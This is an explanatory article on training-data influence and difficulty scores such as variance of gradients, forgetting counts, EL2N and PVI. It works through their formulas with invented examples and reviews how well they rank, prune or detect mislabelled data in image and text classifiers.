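# Training-data influence scores such as variance of gradients, and whether they work beyond vision

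## What it means for a training example to influence a model

An influence score ranks training examples by their importance to a machine-learning model. Researchers compute it from by-products of training, such as saved copies of the model, the gradients that guided its updates, or the confidence of its predictions. One such score, variance of gradients (VoG), measures how much a particular gradient changes from one saved copy to the next. Engineers use the rankings to shrink datasets and find wrong labels, and sometimes to trace a model's mistakes back to the data behind them. Most of the scores come from work on image classifiers. In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) pointed out that researchers knew relatively little about how well the scores work on language, and tested five on a text classifier.

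### The by-products of training

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, for example, computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become probabilities of 88% and 12%. The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the label, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Here, the loss is 0.13 if the photograph is labelled "cat" and 2.13 if it is labelled "dog".

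Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. At each step, the training algorithm computes this gradient on a small batch of examples and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. VoG uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the input, which measures how much a logit would change if each pixel changed slightly.

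Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining fits the parameters to a very large body of text, typically by having the model predict missing or following tokens. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A text classifier gives one label to a whole text, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. A generative model produces text token by token, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position. This difference matters for influence scores because a classifier's training example has one label and one loss, so "the logit of the correct class" refers to a single number. In a generative model, the phrase could refer to any of several hundred positions in a passage.

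### Leaving one example out

The plainest meaning of influence is counterfactual: how would the trained model differ if the example had been absent? Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, trace the idea to work on regression by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. For a training example *z* and a test example *t*, leave-one-out influence is

loss on *t* after training without *z* − loss on *t* after training with *z*.

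A positive value means that removing *z* raises the loss, so *z* was helping. The same subtraction works for accuracy over a whole test set. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) stresses that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. Changing any of these may raise the example's value or reduce it to zero.

The way influence is defined can change which training examples rank as most influential. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed influence exactly for a simple regression model on pictures of clothing. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the logit. The order also differed depending on whether an example was removed or its weight was changed. Two influence methods can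 therefore disagree even when each correctly estimates the quantity it is meant to measure, so disagreement alone is poor evidence that either estimate is bad.

Computing leave-one-out influence for a dataset of *n* examples takes at least *n* + 1 complete training runs. In practice it takes more, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two models trained on identical data give somewhat different predictions. Removing one example usually has a smaller effect than this noise. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise slowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of models grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models. For a check on GPT2-small, a language model tiny by current standards, *LoRIF* (2026) reports using 50 random seeds, with one full training run and 50 single-example deletions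 for each, a total of 2,550 runs to measure the influence of 50 examples.

It takes less computation to train many models on random subsets and compare the average loss of those that had the example with the average loss of those that did not, because every model can be used to assess every example. Feldman and Zhang introduced this method and still used 2,000 models for the image collection ImageNet and 4,000 for the much smaller CIFAR-10, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd. Anand and colleagues observe that many companies can train a production model only once, and wanted scores that could be computed from a single run. Some scores that need less computation, including influence functions and TracIn, use gradients to approximate the effect of retraining. Others, including VoG, rank examples by some property of the training run without estimating that effect.

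### Two identical examples

Leave-one-out influence has a defect that no amount of computing power can remove, as a one-nearest-neighbour classifier shows. This classifier stores its training examples and gives a new photograph the label of the closest one. Jia (2020) explains in *What is my data worth?* that examples farther away have no effect on the prediction. Suppose the new photograph shows a cat, and the training set contains two identical photographs labelled "cat" at distance 1 from it and one labelled "dog" at distance 2.

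| Removed from training | Closest remaining photograph | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either cat, at distance 1 | Cat |
| One cat | The other cat, at distance 1 | Cat |
| The dog | Either cat, at distance 1 | Cat |
| Both cats | The dog, at distance 2 | Dog |

All three photographs have a leave-one-out influence of zero, even though the two cat photographs together determine the prediction and the dog photograph contributes nothing to getting it right. An individual influence of zero therefore does not mean that the data had no effect.

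The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, handles the case better. It averages what an example adds over every order in which the examples could be added. A cat photograph corrects the prediction whenever it is added before its twin, which happens in half the orders, so each cat gets ½ and the dog gets 0. This takes far more computation than before, since an exact calculation may require training a model on every possible subset of the data.

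Duplicates are common in real datasets, so this problem matters in practice. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) took a small two-dimensional dataset in which three points had non-zero leave-one-out values. When they copied every point once, all the values became zero. Similar points can have the same effect as exact copies. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes a small neural network trained on a few clusters of points, where only the point alone in its cluster had any leave-one-out influence.

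Language models show a weaker version of the effect. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo on random halves of a set of question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, and others came in groups of five, with the original answer plus four versions that each had one token swapped. Self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example, averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates. But when the researchers prompted the models with the question alone, the output overlapped with the true answer about five times as much for the records with near-duplicates (0.36 against 0.07 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap). Self-influence would therefore have ranked the records with near-duplicates as the lower privacy or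 copyright risk, even though the models reproduced them more closely.

### Four readings of a high score

People who use influence scores tend to slide between four claims about an example with a high score:

1. The example is difficult, meaning that the model fits it late, unsteadily or with low confidence.
2. It is useful, meaning that a model trained without it would be less accurate on new data.
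3. It is mislabelled.
4. It caused some particular behaviour of the model.

Two pictures show how these differ. One is an ordinary tabby that an annotator mislabelled "dog". The other is a hairless sphynx cat, correctly labelled "cat", the only hairless cat in the dataset.

Both are difficult. The rest of the data suggests a different label for each, so the loss on each stays high until the model in effect memorises it. Both should also have high self-influence, because a model that never saw the picture would probably predict a different label. *GEX* (Kim, Kim and Yang) gives this as the reason self-influence can expose label errors, but its toy dataset shows the limits of that inference. The dataset has ten sparse points in the middle of a dense ring of the opposite class. The labels are correct by construction, yet leave-one-out retraining gave those ten points much higher self-influence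 than the rest.

The pictures differ in usefulness. The sphynx may be the only example that helps the model recognize a hairless cat when a user uploads one. The tabby can only teach the model something false, and Ghorbani and Zou found in medical data that removing the least valuable examples improved the predictor. The sphynx's usefulness still depends on the test. If the test photographs include no hairless cats, removing the sphynx may not change accuracy. If the dataset contains a second sphynx picture, each of the two might look worthless by itself.

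Only the tabby is mislabelled. A score that measures only difficulty can't show which picture has the wrong label, so someone has to look at the pictures.

The claim about causes is different because it concerns both a training example and a particular output. If the model labels a different tabby on the same sofa "dog", the mislabelled picture is a possible cause. It probably has nothing to do with how the model labels a poodle. One number per example cannot show this difference, however well it is computed. Attribution methods therefore score pairs, estimating how much each training example contributed to one particular output.

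### How researchers test a score

The most common test is pruning. Anand and colleagues scored every example in SNLI, a public dataset of sentence pairs, and removed a share of them from one end of the ranking. They then retrained a small pretrained text model on the rest and measured its accuracy. They call the two ends of the ranking "easy" and "hard", but warn that a human reader would often, though not always, agree with those terms.

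The result means little without a random baseline, in which the experimenter removes the same number of examples at random. Large datasets are repetitive, so a model may lose hardly any accuracy when a fair part of the data is removed, whatever the method of choosing. A score should therefore be credited only with its improvement over random selection, which is harder to beat than it sounds because a random sample roughly preserves the mix of the original data. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) consider a large dataset with ten equally common kinds of example, from which only ten examples can be kept. A random draw covers 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5 kinds, on average. In one of their experiments, keeping the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 kinds, while a method that checked what it had already chosen covered 9.7. A fixed score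 ignores whether a near-copy is already in the set, and Bai and Zhi found that picking the top scorers could give lower accuracy than picking at random.

To test whether a score picks out wrong labels, researchers deliberately mislabel some examples. Ghorbani and Zou flipped 600 of 3,000 labels in a spam dataset and 100 of 1,000 in each of two image datasets, then inspected the examples from lowest value to highest and measured how early the flipped ones appeared. Shapley values placed them early in the order in all three cases. Leave-one-out values did reasonably well with one of the three models but about as well as random inspection with the other two, so a measure can match the counterfactual definition and still detect errors poorly. A useful score has to find errors at a higher rate than random selection does. When Li and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the labels in CIFAR-10, about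 a fifth of the labels in a random tenth of the data were wrong. Researchers usually choose the wrong labels at random, whereas human annotators mostly confuse things that look alike, so these tests probably overstate how well a score finds real mistakes.

The direct way to test a score meant to estimate counterfactual influence is to retrain the model and compare the result with the score's prediction. The standard version of this test is the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains on each and records the model's output on a test example. For each subset, the attribution method predicts that output by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets. According to *Bergson* (2026), which documents a software library for attribution,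 this requires hundreds of retraining runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, reduced the number of runs needed by correcting biases that come from using few subsets and few repeats. On a small image model, 32 subsets with their correction gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that, in neural networks, many estimates that take little compute have often aligned poorly with the true outcome of retraining. Adding up the effects of single examples may be part of the problem. The methods in *Bergson* assume that the effect of removing a group of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. For the two identical cats, that sum is zero, but removing both changes the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that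 the influence of a group of related examples is generally larger than the sum of their individual influences.

Most researchers can't retrain a large language model hundreds of times, so they rely on smaller tests. In one such test, *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, plants falsehoods in the training data, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". It then removes the ten top-ranked examples for each affected name, retrains the model and counts how often it still gives the false answer. That rate fell further when the rankings came from attribution methods than when they came from simpler baselines. Such a drop is good evidence that the removed examples mattered as a group, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed or whether the ranking missed others that had the same effect.

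## Variance of gradients: how it is computed and what it found in images

Variance of gradients gives an image a high score if its pixels' effect on the model's output keeps changing during training. Agarwal and Hooker (2020) proposed it in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* as a way to pick out the few images in a large dataset that most deserve a person's attention, and Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2022) expanded the paper under the same title. Both versions start from the hypothesis that gradients stabilize early for examples that are easy to learn and keep changing for examples that are hard to learn.

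The score requires one gradient per image per checkpoint, so scoring the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with three checkpoints takes roughly as much compute as three extra passes through the data. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with the c-score, another difficulty score, which can require training up to 20,000 networks for one dataset.

### From pixels to a score

Agarwal and colleagues start with one image and one checkpoint. They take the logit of the image's labelled class, or of the class the model predicts if there is no label, and compute that logit's gradient with respect to every pixel. A colour image has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, and they average the three gradients, so opposite effects in two colours cancel.

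The result is a grid of numbers the size of the picture. Researchers often draw such grids as heatmaps, called saliency maps, to show which parts of a picture affect a prediction. VoG measures how much the map changes across checkpoints.

Write *S*(*t*, *i*) for the gradient at pixel *i* and checkpoint *t*, with *K* checkpoints and *N* pixels. The mean gradient at each pixel is

μ(*i*) = (1/*K*) × the sum over *t* of *S*(*t*, *i*).

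The spread at each pixel is

σ(*i*) = √[(1/*K*) × the sum over *t* of (*S*(*t*, *i*) − μ(*i*))²].

The raw score is the average spread over all the pixels:

VoG = (1/*N*) × the sum over *i* of σ(*i*).

Finally, class normalisation compares the image with others of its class:

normalised VoG = (VoG − class mean) / class standard deviation.

The formula takes a square root, so the "variance" in the name is a standard deviation. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024), which compares 13 difficulty scores, gives the formula with the root in the same place.

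Two invented pictures of two pixels each, with three checkpoints, show the arithmetic. Each bracket holds the gradients of the first and second pixel.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Spread, pixel 1 | Spread, pixel 2 | VoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady picture | (0.9, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Unsteady picture | (0.2, −0.5) | (1.0, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.1) | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

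In the steady picture, the first pixel's gradient has a mean of 1.0 and deviations of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The average squared deviation is 0.0067, and its square root is 0.08. The second pixel's gradient never changes, so the picture's score, which is the average over both pixels, is 0.04. The size of a gradient doesn't affect the score. The first pixel has a strong effect on the logit throughout, but it adds little to the score because that effect is nearly constant.

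If pictures of this class have a mean VoG of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the normalised scores are −1.6 for the steady picture and 3.1 for the unsteady one.

The 2020 paper averages the squared deviations over the pixels before taking the square root, which gives 0.06 and 0.53. The two pictures keep the same order here, but the two formulas can rank other pictures differently. For example, the 2022 formula scores a picture with pixel spreads of 1 and 0 below one with spreads of 0.6 and 0.6 (0.5 against 0.6), while the 2020 formula scores it higher (0.71 against 0.6).

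It is also unclear which version of the score some of the published results use. The code that Agarwal and colleagues released can produce a raw score, a class-normalised score or an "absolute" class-normalised score. With ordinary normalisation, any image steadier than its class average gets a negative score. Yet the 50 ImageNet test images that the paper shows as the lowest and highest have scores from 0.0000 to 6.2. If these are absolute values of normalised scores, zero means average for the class, and the steady picture above would score 1.6 and rank as harder than a typical picture.

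### What a pixel gradient can measure

The hypothesis behind VoG concerns the gradient updates that change a model's parameters, but the formula uses gradients with respect to the pixels. It does not measure how an image changed the parameters, so VoG does not estimate counterfactual influence. Agarwal and colleagues also compute VoG for test images, and some score very highly even though they cannot have influenced the trained model, since they were not used in training.

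VoG is also only indirectly connected with difficulty. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient is the list of weights. At each checkpoint, every picture labelled "cat" therefore has the same gradient, so all of them have the same VoG, whether they show an ordinary tabby or the only hairless sphynx in the dataset. VoG can distinguish pictures with the same label only because a deep network's response to one pixel depends on the others.

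Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, identify a more basic problem with logit gradients. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can therefore change the pixel gradients arbitrarily without changing any probability or loss.

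Adding the same function at every checkpoint doesn't change VoG, because it shifts the mean gradient by as much as each separate gradient. If the function differs between checkpoints, VoG changes even though the model's probabilities at each checkpoint stay the same. For example, suppose the function adds 0, 1 and −1 to the second pixel's gradient in the steady picture at the three checkpoints. That pixel's spread rises from 0 to 0.82, and the picture's VoG rises from 0.04 to 0.45, almost as high as the unsteady picture's.

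Such drifts are possible in principle, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like. In their experiments, training that brought this implicit model closer to the real data made the gradient maps more informative, and training that moved it further from the data made them less informative. If they are right, VoG may partly reflect how typical a picture looks for its class, which is related to but different from how hard the picture is to classify.

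### Test errors and the look of the pictures

Agarwal and colleagues first tested VoG on a problem where they could measure difficulty directly. They drew points from two round clusters on a plane and trained a network with one hidden layer of ten units for 15 epochs (passes through the training data). The points nearest the boundary between the two predicted classes had the highest scores. The network made no test errors, so the experiment could relate scores only to closeness to the boundary, not to errors.

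For photographs, they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes. They trained ResNets, a standard family of image networks, and sorted the test images into ten equal groups by VoG.

| Dataset | Network | Checkpoints | Overall test error | Error by VoG band, approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | One every 10 epochs, for 350 epochs | 10.4% | 10% to 20% |
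| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | One every 10 epochs, for 350 epochs | 33.1% | 30% to 40% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 32 over the whole of training | 23.3% | 22% to 27% |

Errors became more common as VoG rose on all three datasets, which supports treating VoG as a difficulty score, at least on average. But the separation is modest. On ImageNet, even the tenth of images with the highest VoG had nearly three correct classifications for every mistake.

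The extremes of the ranking differ more sharply. The network misclassified 15 of the 25 ImageNet test images displayed as highest-scoring, including a bee labelled as a paintbrush, a monarch butterfly as a fountain pen and an artichoke as a mixing bowl. It misclassified three of the 25 displayed as lowest-scoring, and two of those labels were nearly correct: "tub" for a bathtub and "cassette player" for a cassette. The researchers computed these scores from the predicted class, without using the true labels, so an engineer could use VoG to choose which unlabelled images to check.

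Agarwal and colleagues also describe visual differences between the two ends of the ranking. Low-scoring images tend to have plain, often white backgrounds with the object in the centre. High-scoring images tend to have cluttered backgrounds, or to show the object from an unusual angle, partly hidden, blurred or so close that much of it falls outside the frame. The researchers based these descriptions on looking at the 25 most extreme images in selected classes, so this is weak evidence about the large middle of the ranking.

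A controlled test by Seedat and colleagues gives the descriptions some support. They altered images by small and large amounts, for example enlarging them twofold or tenfold, or shifting them by 5 or 20 pixels. All the difficulty scores they examined rose as the alterations grew larger, and scores based on gradients or losses changed more than scores based on probabilities.

Classes with higher average VoG scores also tended to have higher error rates. Agarwal and Hooker found a correlation of 0.65 between the two on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100. They call the relationship weak, and the CIFAR-10 figure is based on only ten classes.

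### Early and late checkpoints

In these experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used checkpoints from the whole of training. They also computed VoG separately from the first three epochs and the last three. High scores from the late checkpoints went with more test errors, as before, but high scores from the early checkpoints went with fewer.

They explain this by what the network is learning at each stage. Early in training, the updates depend mainly on easy examples, so the gradients of easy pictures change most. Later those gradients have settled, and difficult pictures account for most of the change. The early scores also reflected a crude reliance on colour. The apples with the lowest early scores were mostly red, and the lowest-scoring pictures in the class "boy" tended to show red shirts.

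An invented example with one pixel and six checkpoints shows how much the score depends on which checkpoints are used. The gradients are 0.1, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 for a picture that the model fits early, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 for one that it fits late.

| Checkpoints used | VoG of the picture fitted early | VoG of the picture fitted late |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.37 | 0.05 |
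| Last three | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| All six | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The late checkpoints rank the second picture as harder, while the early ones give the opposite order. Using all six still ranks the first picture as harder, because its rapid early change outweighs all later change.

On ImageNet, scores from all 32 checkpoints at least ranked the bands in the expected direction, but including the earlier checkpoints seems to have weakened the signal. Error ranged from roughly 22% to 27% across the bands with all the checkpoints, and from roughly 15% to 27% with only the late ones. Agarwal and colleagues call the difference minimal and recommend the last three checkpoints as sufficient, but their plots suggest that the last three are considerably better. The gap between the two choices was even wider on CIFAR-100.

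One weakness in the evidence for the reversal is that the early plots use the half-trained network's errors. On ImageNet, these error rates ran from about 45% to 60%, far above the finished network's 23%. The plots therefore show that early VoG tracks which images are easy for the network at that stage, but they do not show how well it predicts the finished network's errors.

The other weakness is that the reversal depends on how the network is trained. The main text reports it for all datasets and networks, but according to the appendix, it appeared on CIFAR only with an early learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the standard runs began at 0.1, a hundred times higher. At the higher rate, the network may pass through the early stage before the first checkpoint, so an engineer can't tell from the epoch number alone whether a checkpoint counts as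 early. This is a practical problem with pretrained text models, which have already learned a great deal before fine-tuning begins.

### Images from outside the training data

If VoG reflects how unusual a picture is, it should also be high for pictures unlike anything in the training data, which are called out-of-distribution examples. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits altered by 15 kinds of corruption, and compared VoG with nine methods designed to detect such examples.

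They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the average and standard deviation over the 15 corruptions for each of the five best methods.

| Method | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder GAN | 95.9 | 7.9 |
| Autoencoder | 89.9 | 18.5 |
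| VoG | 85.4 | 10.3 |
| Gaussian | 80.6 | 29.7 |
| Principal component analysis | 77.7 | 30.9 |

Both methods that beat VoG require training an autoencoder, an extra network that learns to compress and reconstruct images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. VoG uses checkpoints that already exist. It also performed more consistently across the corruptions than most of its rivals, some of which did very well on some corruptions and failed on others. This is a good result for a score that wasn't designed for this task, although digits are among the simplest images in use.

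The appendix contains a harder comparison, against the maximum softmax probability. This is the probability the model assigns to the class it ranks highest, and computing it takes only one forward pass through the trained network. The researchers trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and tested each on five sources of unfamiliar images. VoG had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 15 comparisons and was ahead by 2.6 points on average.

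The results behind that average vary widely by network. VoG led by 6.2 points on a wide ResNet and by 3.0 on ResNet-18, but trailed by 1.4 on a DenseNet. On ResNet-18 and the DenseNet it also lost by 7.6 points on pure random noise, presumably the easiest kind of image to reject. The appendix describes VoG as winning "by large margins", which fits the wide ResNet result but not the DenseNet one.

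The effect nearly disappears on ImageNet-O, a dataset of pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because classifiers confidently mislabel them. About 30% of these pictures fell in the highest quarter of VoG scores and 24% in the lowest, whereas an uninformative score would put 25% in each. A warning would be most valuable for pictures like these, because the model's confidence doesn't indicate that the label is wrong.

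### Do two training runs give the same ranking?

A person who audits a dataset with VoG usually has one training run, so it matters whether a second run would pick out the same images. Agarwal and colleagues say it would. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and found similar error rates in each VoG band. This doesn't show that the runs agree on individual images, because two runs could put entirely different images in the highest tenth and still have the same error rate there.

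They also measured how much each image's score varied over ten random starts. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation averaged 3.81 × 10⁻⁹, which they call negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on how much scores differ between images. The ranking is almost perfectly stable if raw scores typically differ by a thousandth, but mostly noise if they differ by a few billionths.

The paper reports the spread of scores only for an experiment in which the researchers shuffled some of the labels. Among the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.54. If the stability figure were on the same scale, independent runs would agree to within about one part in 140 million of that spread, which is hard to believe of networks with different random starts. The two figures probably refer to different versions of the score.

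In the same passage, changing the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) moved CIFAR-10 scores by 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ on average, about 5,000 times as much as changing the random start. On CIFAR-100, changing the random start moved scores by 9.6 × 10⁻⁶. These differences are also hard to interpret, because they could reflect real sensitivity to the training setup or only a change in the scale of the raw scores.

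In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and computed VoG and several other difficulty scores. Ranking images avoids the problem of scale, but they found that every score ranked most images inconsistently between runs, because the differences in score between images ranked next to each other are small compared with the random variation.

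Averaging over a few runs did not remove the inconsistency. Kwok and colleagues compared rankings based on two separate sets of five runs. Between the two rankings, the median image moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3% to 10%), depending on the score. When they split the dataset into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of the images fell in different halves in the two sets of runs. These ranges cover all the scores compared and do not show whether VoG was better or worse than the rest.

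Seedat and colleagues tested how consistently different scores rank the same data by retraining with new random seeds and measuring the rank correlation between runs. Scores that follow a model's probabilities, logits or losses during training gave the most consistent rankings, as did one score based on distances between examples. The other scores, including VoG, varied more from run to run. This result is more informative than the tiny deviations in the original paper because it concerns the order of the images, which is what an engineer uses. It suggests that rough conclusions from VoG are safer than decisions about individual images.

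Kwok and colleagues also found that a single common direction accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores, which they interpret as a shared notion of difficulty. VoG was one of four scores that each added something distinct, but these four distinct parts together made up only about 10% of the variation. Simpler scores therefore capture much of what VoG detects, and it is unclear whether the rest is useful information about the images or a peculiarity of pixel gradients.

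Researchers still use VoG, but sometimes in combination with other scores. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image models in scientific fields, rescales VoG and five other difficulty scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them. The stated reason is that a single score risks confusing difficulty with membership in a particular subgroup of the data. The study describes VoG as the variance of gradient *magnitudes*, which, read literally, differs from the original formula. A pixel gradient that flips from 1 to −1 has a constant magnitude, so it would add nothing to the variance of magnitudes but a great deal to the original score.

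Averaging different scores may make the measure less dependent on the quirks of any one of them, but it does little to reduce random variation between runs. When Kwok and colleagues used the common direction as a score, its rankings varied from run to run about as much as a single score's rankings did on average.

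## Scores built from confidence and forgetting

Most difficulty scores are simpler than VoG. The common ones use only the probabilities the model gives to an example's possible labels, so they apply to text as easily as to images. Not all of them came from vision research, since forgetting scores and EL2N were first used with image classifiers, but average confidence, variability and PVI were first used with text classifiers.

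### Counting mistakes and averaging probabilities

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as a switch from classifying a training example correctly to classifying it wrongly. Let *a*(*t*) be 1 if the network is right about the example at check *t* and 0 if it is wrong. Then

forgetting score = the number of checks *t* with *a*(*t*) = 1 and *a*(*t* + 1) = 0.

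Checking every example after every update would take too much compute, so Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it appears in a training batch, normally once per epoch. Their count of forgetting events therefore misses any case where the network forgets an example and relearns it between two checks.

An example that the network never gets right has no forgetting events, which would place it among the easiest. To avoid this, Toneva and colleagues sort such examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. They call an example "unforgettable" if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the training images were unforgettable in all five runs, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST the figure was 92%. All these images have a score of zero, so the score can't rank them by difficulty.

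*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) directly uses *p*(*e*), the probability that the model gives to the labelled class at the end of epoch *e*. The total number of epochs is *E*.

confidence = (1/*E*) × the sum over *e* of *p*(*e*)

variability = √[(1/*E*) × the sum over *e* of (*p*(*e*) − confidence)²]

Variability is calculated like the spread at one pixel in VoG, but from a probability instead of a gradient. Because it depends only on probabilities, shifts shared by all the logits don't affect it, though they can distort VoG.

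Swayamdipta and colleagues plot each example by these two numbers and name three regions of the resulting "data map". Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability.

### The size of the error

GraNd and EL2N measure how strongly an example pulls on the model at one moment of training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define GraNd as the length of the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, averaged over training runs:

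GraNd = the average over runs of ‖gradient of the loss on the example‖.

They argue for it by considering a single training step. Dropping an example from the batch changes the update by the learning rate times that example's gradient. This changes how fast the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the length of the dropped gradient, and the constant is the same whichever example is dropped. An example with a small gradient therefore can't have much effect on any other example's loss at that step.

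The argument doesn't work in reverse, since large gradients can cancel one another out. It also covers only one training step, so GraNd is more closely connected to counterfactual influence than VoG is, but doesn't estimate it.

EL2N is an approximation that needs less compute. It uses *p*, the vector of predicted probabilities, and *y*, the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere.

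EL2N = the average over runs of ‖*p* − *y*‖

If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is the correct one, the differences are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and EL2N for that run is √0.14, or about 0.37. The loss gradient is the sum over classes of each difference times the gradient of that class's logit. If the logit gradients are roughly at right angles to each other and similar in length for all examples, the loss gradient's length is roughly proportional to EL2N. Paul and colleagues found that this approximation became accurate after a few epochs.

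They also compared EL2N with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation values, which estimate self-influence by retraining, and found no apparent correlation across 1,015 CIFAR-100 images. The sample is only 2% of the dataset, but the result is a reason not to treat EL2N as a measure of self-influence.

### Three film reviews

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Three training reviews are labelled "positive": "A wonderful film", "It could have been worse" and "Dull and lifeless". The third label is a mistake. With two classes, EL2N for one run is √2 × (1 − *p*), and the model's prediction matches the label when *p* is above 0.5. The probabilities below are invented, and the last row shows the mislabelled review again in a run where the model memorises it in the final epoch.

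| Review | Probability of "positive", epochs 1 to 5 | Forgetting | Final EL2N | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Ambiguous | 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Mislabelled | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0, sorted as infinite | 1.13 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Mislabelled, then memorised | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.90 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

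In the first three rows, EL2N and confidence both rank the mislabelled review as hardest. Its variability is the lowest of the three, just below that of the easy review, because the model is consistently wrong about it. Forgetting agrees with EL2N only because of the rule for examples the model never learns.

When the model memorises the mislabelled review in the last epoch, that review now counts as unforgettable, like the easy one. Its final EL2N falls below that of the ambiguous review, and its variability becomes the highest in the table. Confidence is the only score that still ranks it as hardest.

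Large models end training with almost no loss on their training examples, as Kwok and colleagues point out. Paul and colleagues therefore compute EL2N early, for example at epoch 20 of 200.

### What the text adds to the label

A model can give a label high probability simply because the label is common. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced PVI, a score that subtracts this advantage. PVI uses two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model. One copy trains on the texts and their labels. The other trains on the same labels with an empty string in place of every text, so it can learn only how common each label is.

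PVI = log₂(probability of the label given the text) − log₂(probability of the label given the empty string)

PVI is measured in bits, and a high value means an easy example. If half the reviews are positive, the second model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5. If the first model gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 for a positive review, that review has a PVI of 0.97 bits. If it gives a probability of 0.20, the PVI is −1.32 bits, which means that the model would have done better without the text.

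When all labels are equally common, PVI ranks examples exactly as the first model's probability does, but the rankings differ when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose 90% of reviews are positive. If the first model gives a positive review's label a probability of 0.90, the review's PVI is zero, because the text has added nothing. A negative review whose label gets a probability of 0.50 has a PVI of 2.32 bits, so it counts as easier even though its label has a lower probability.

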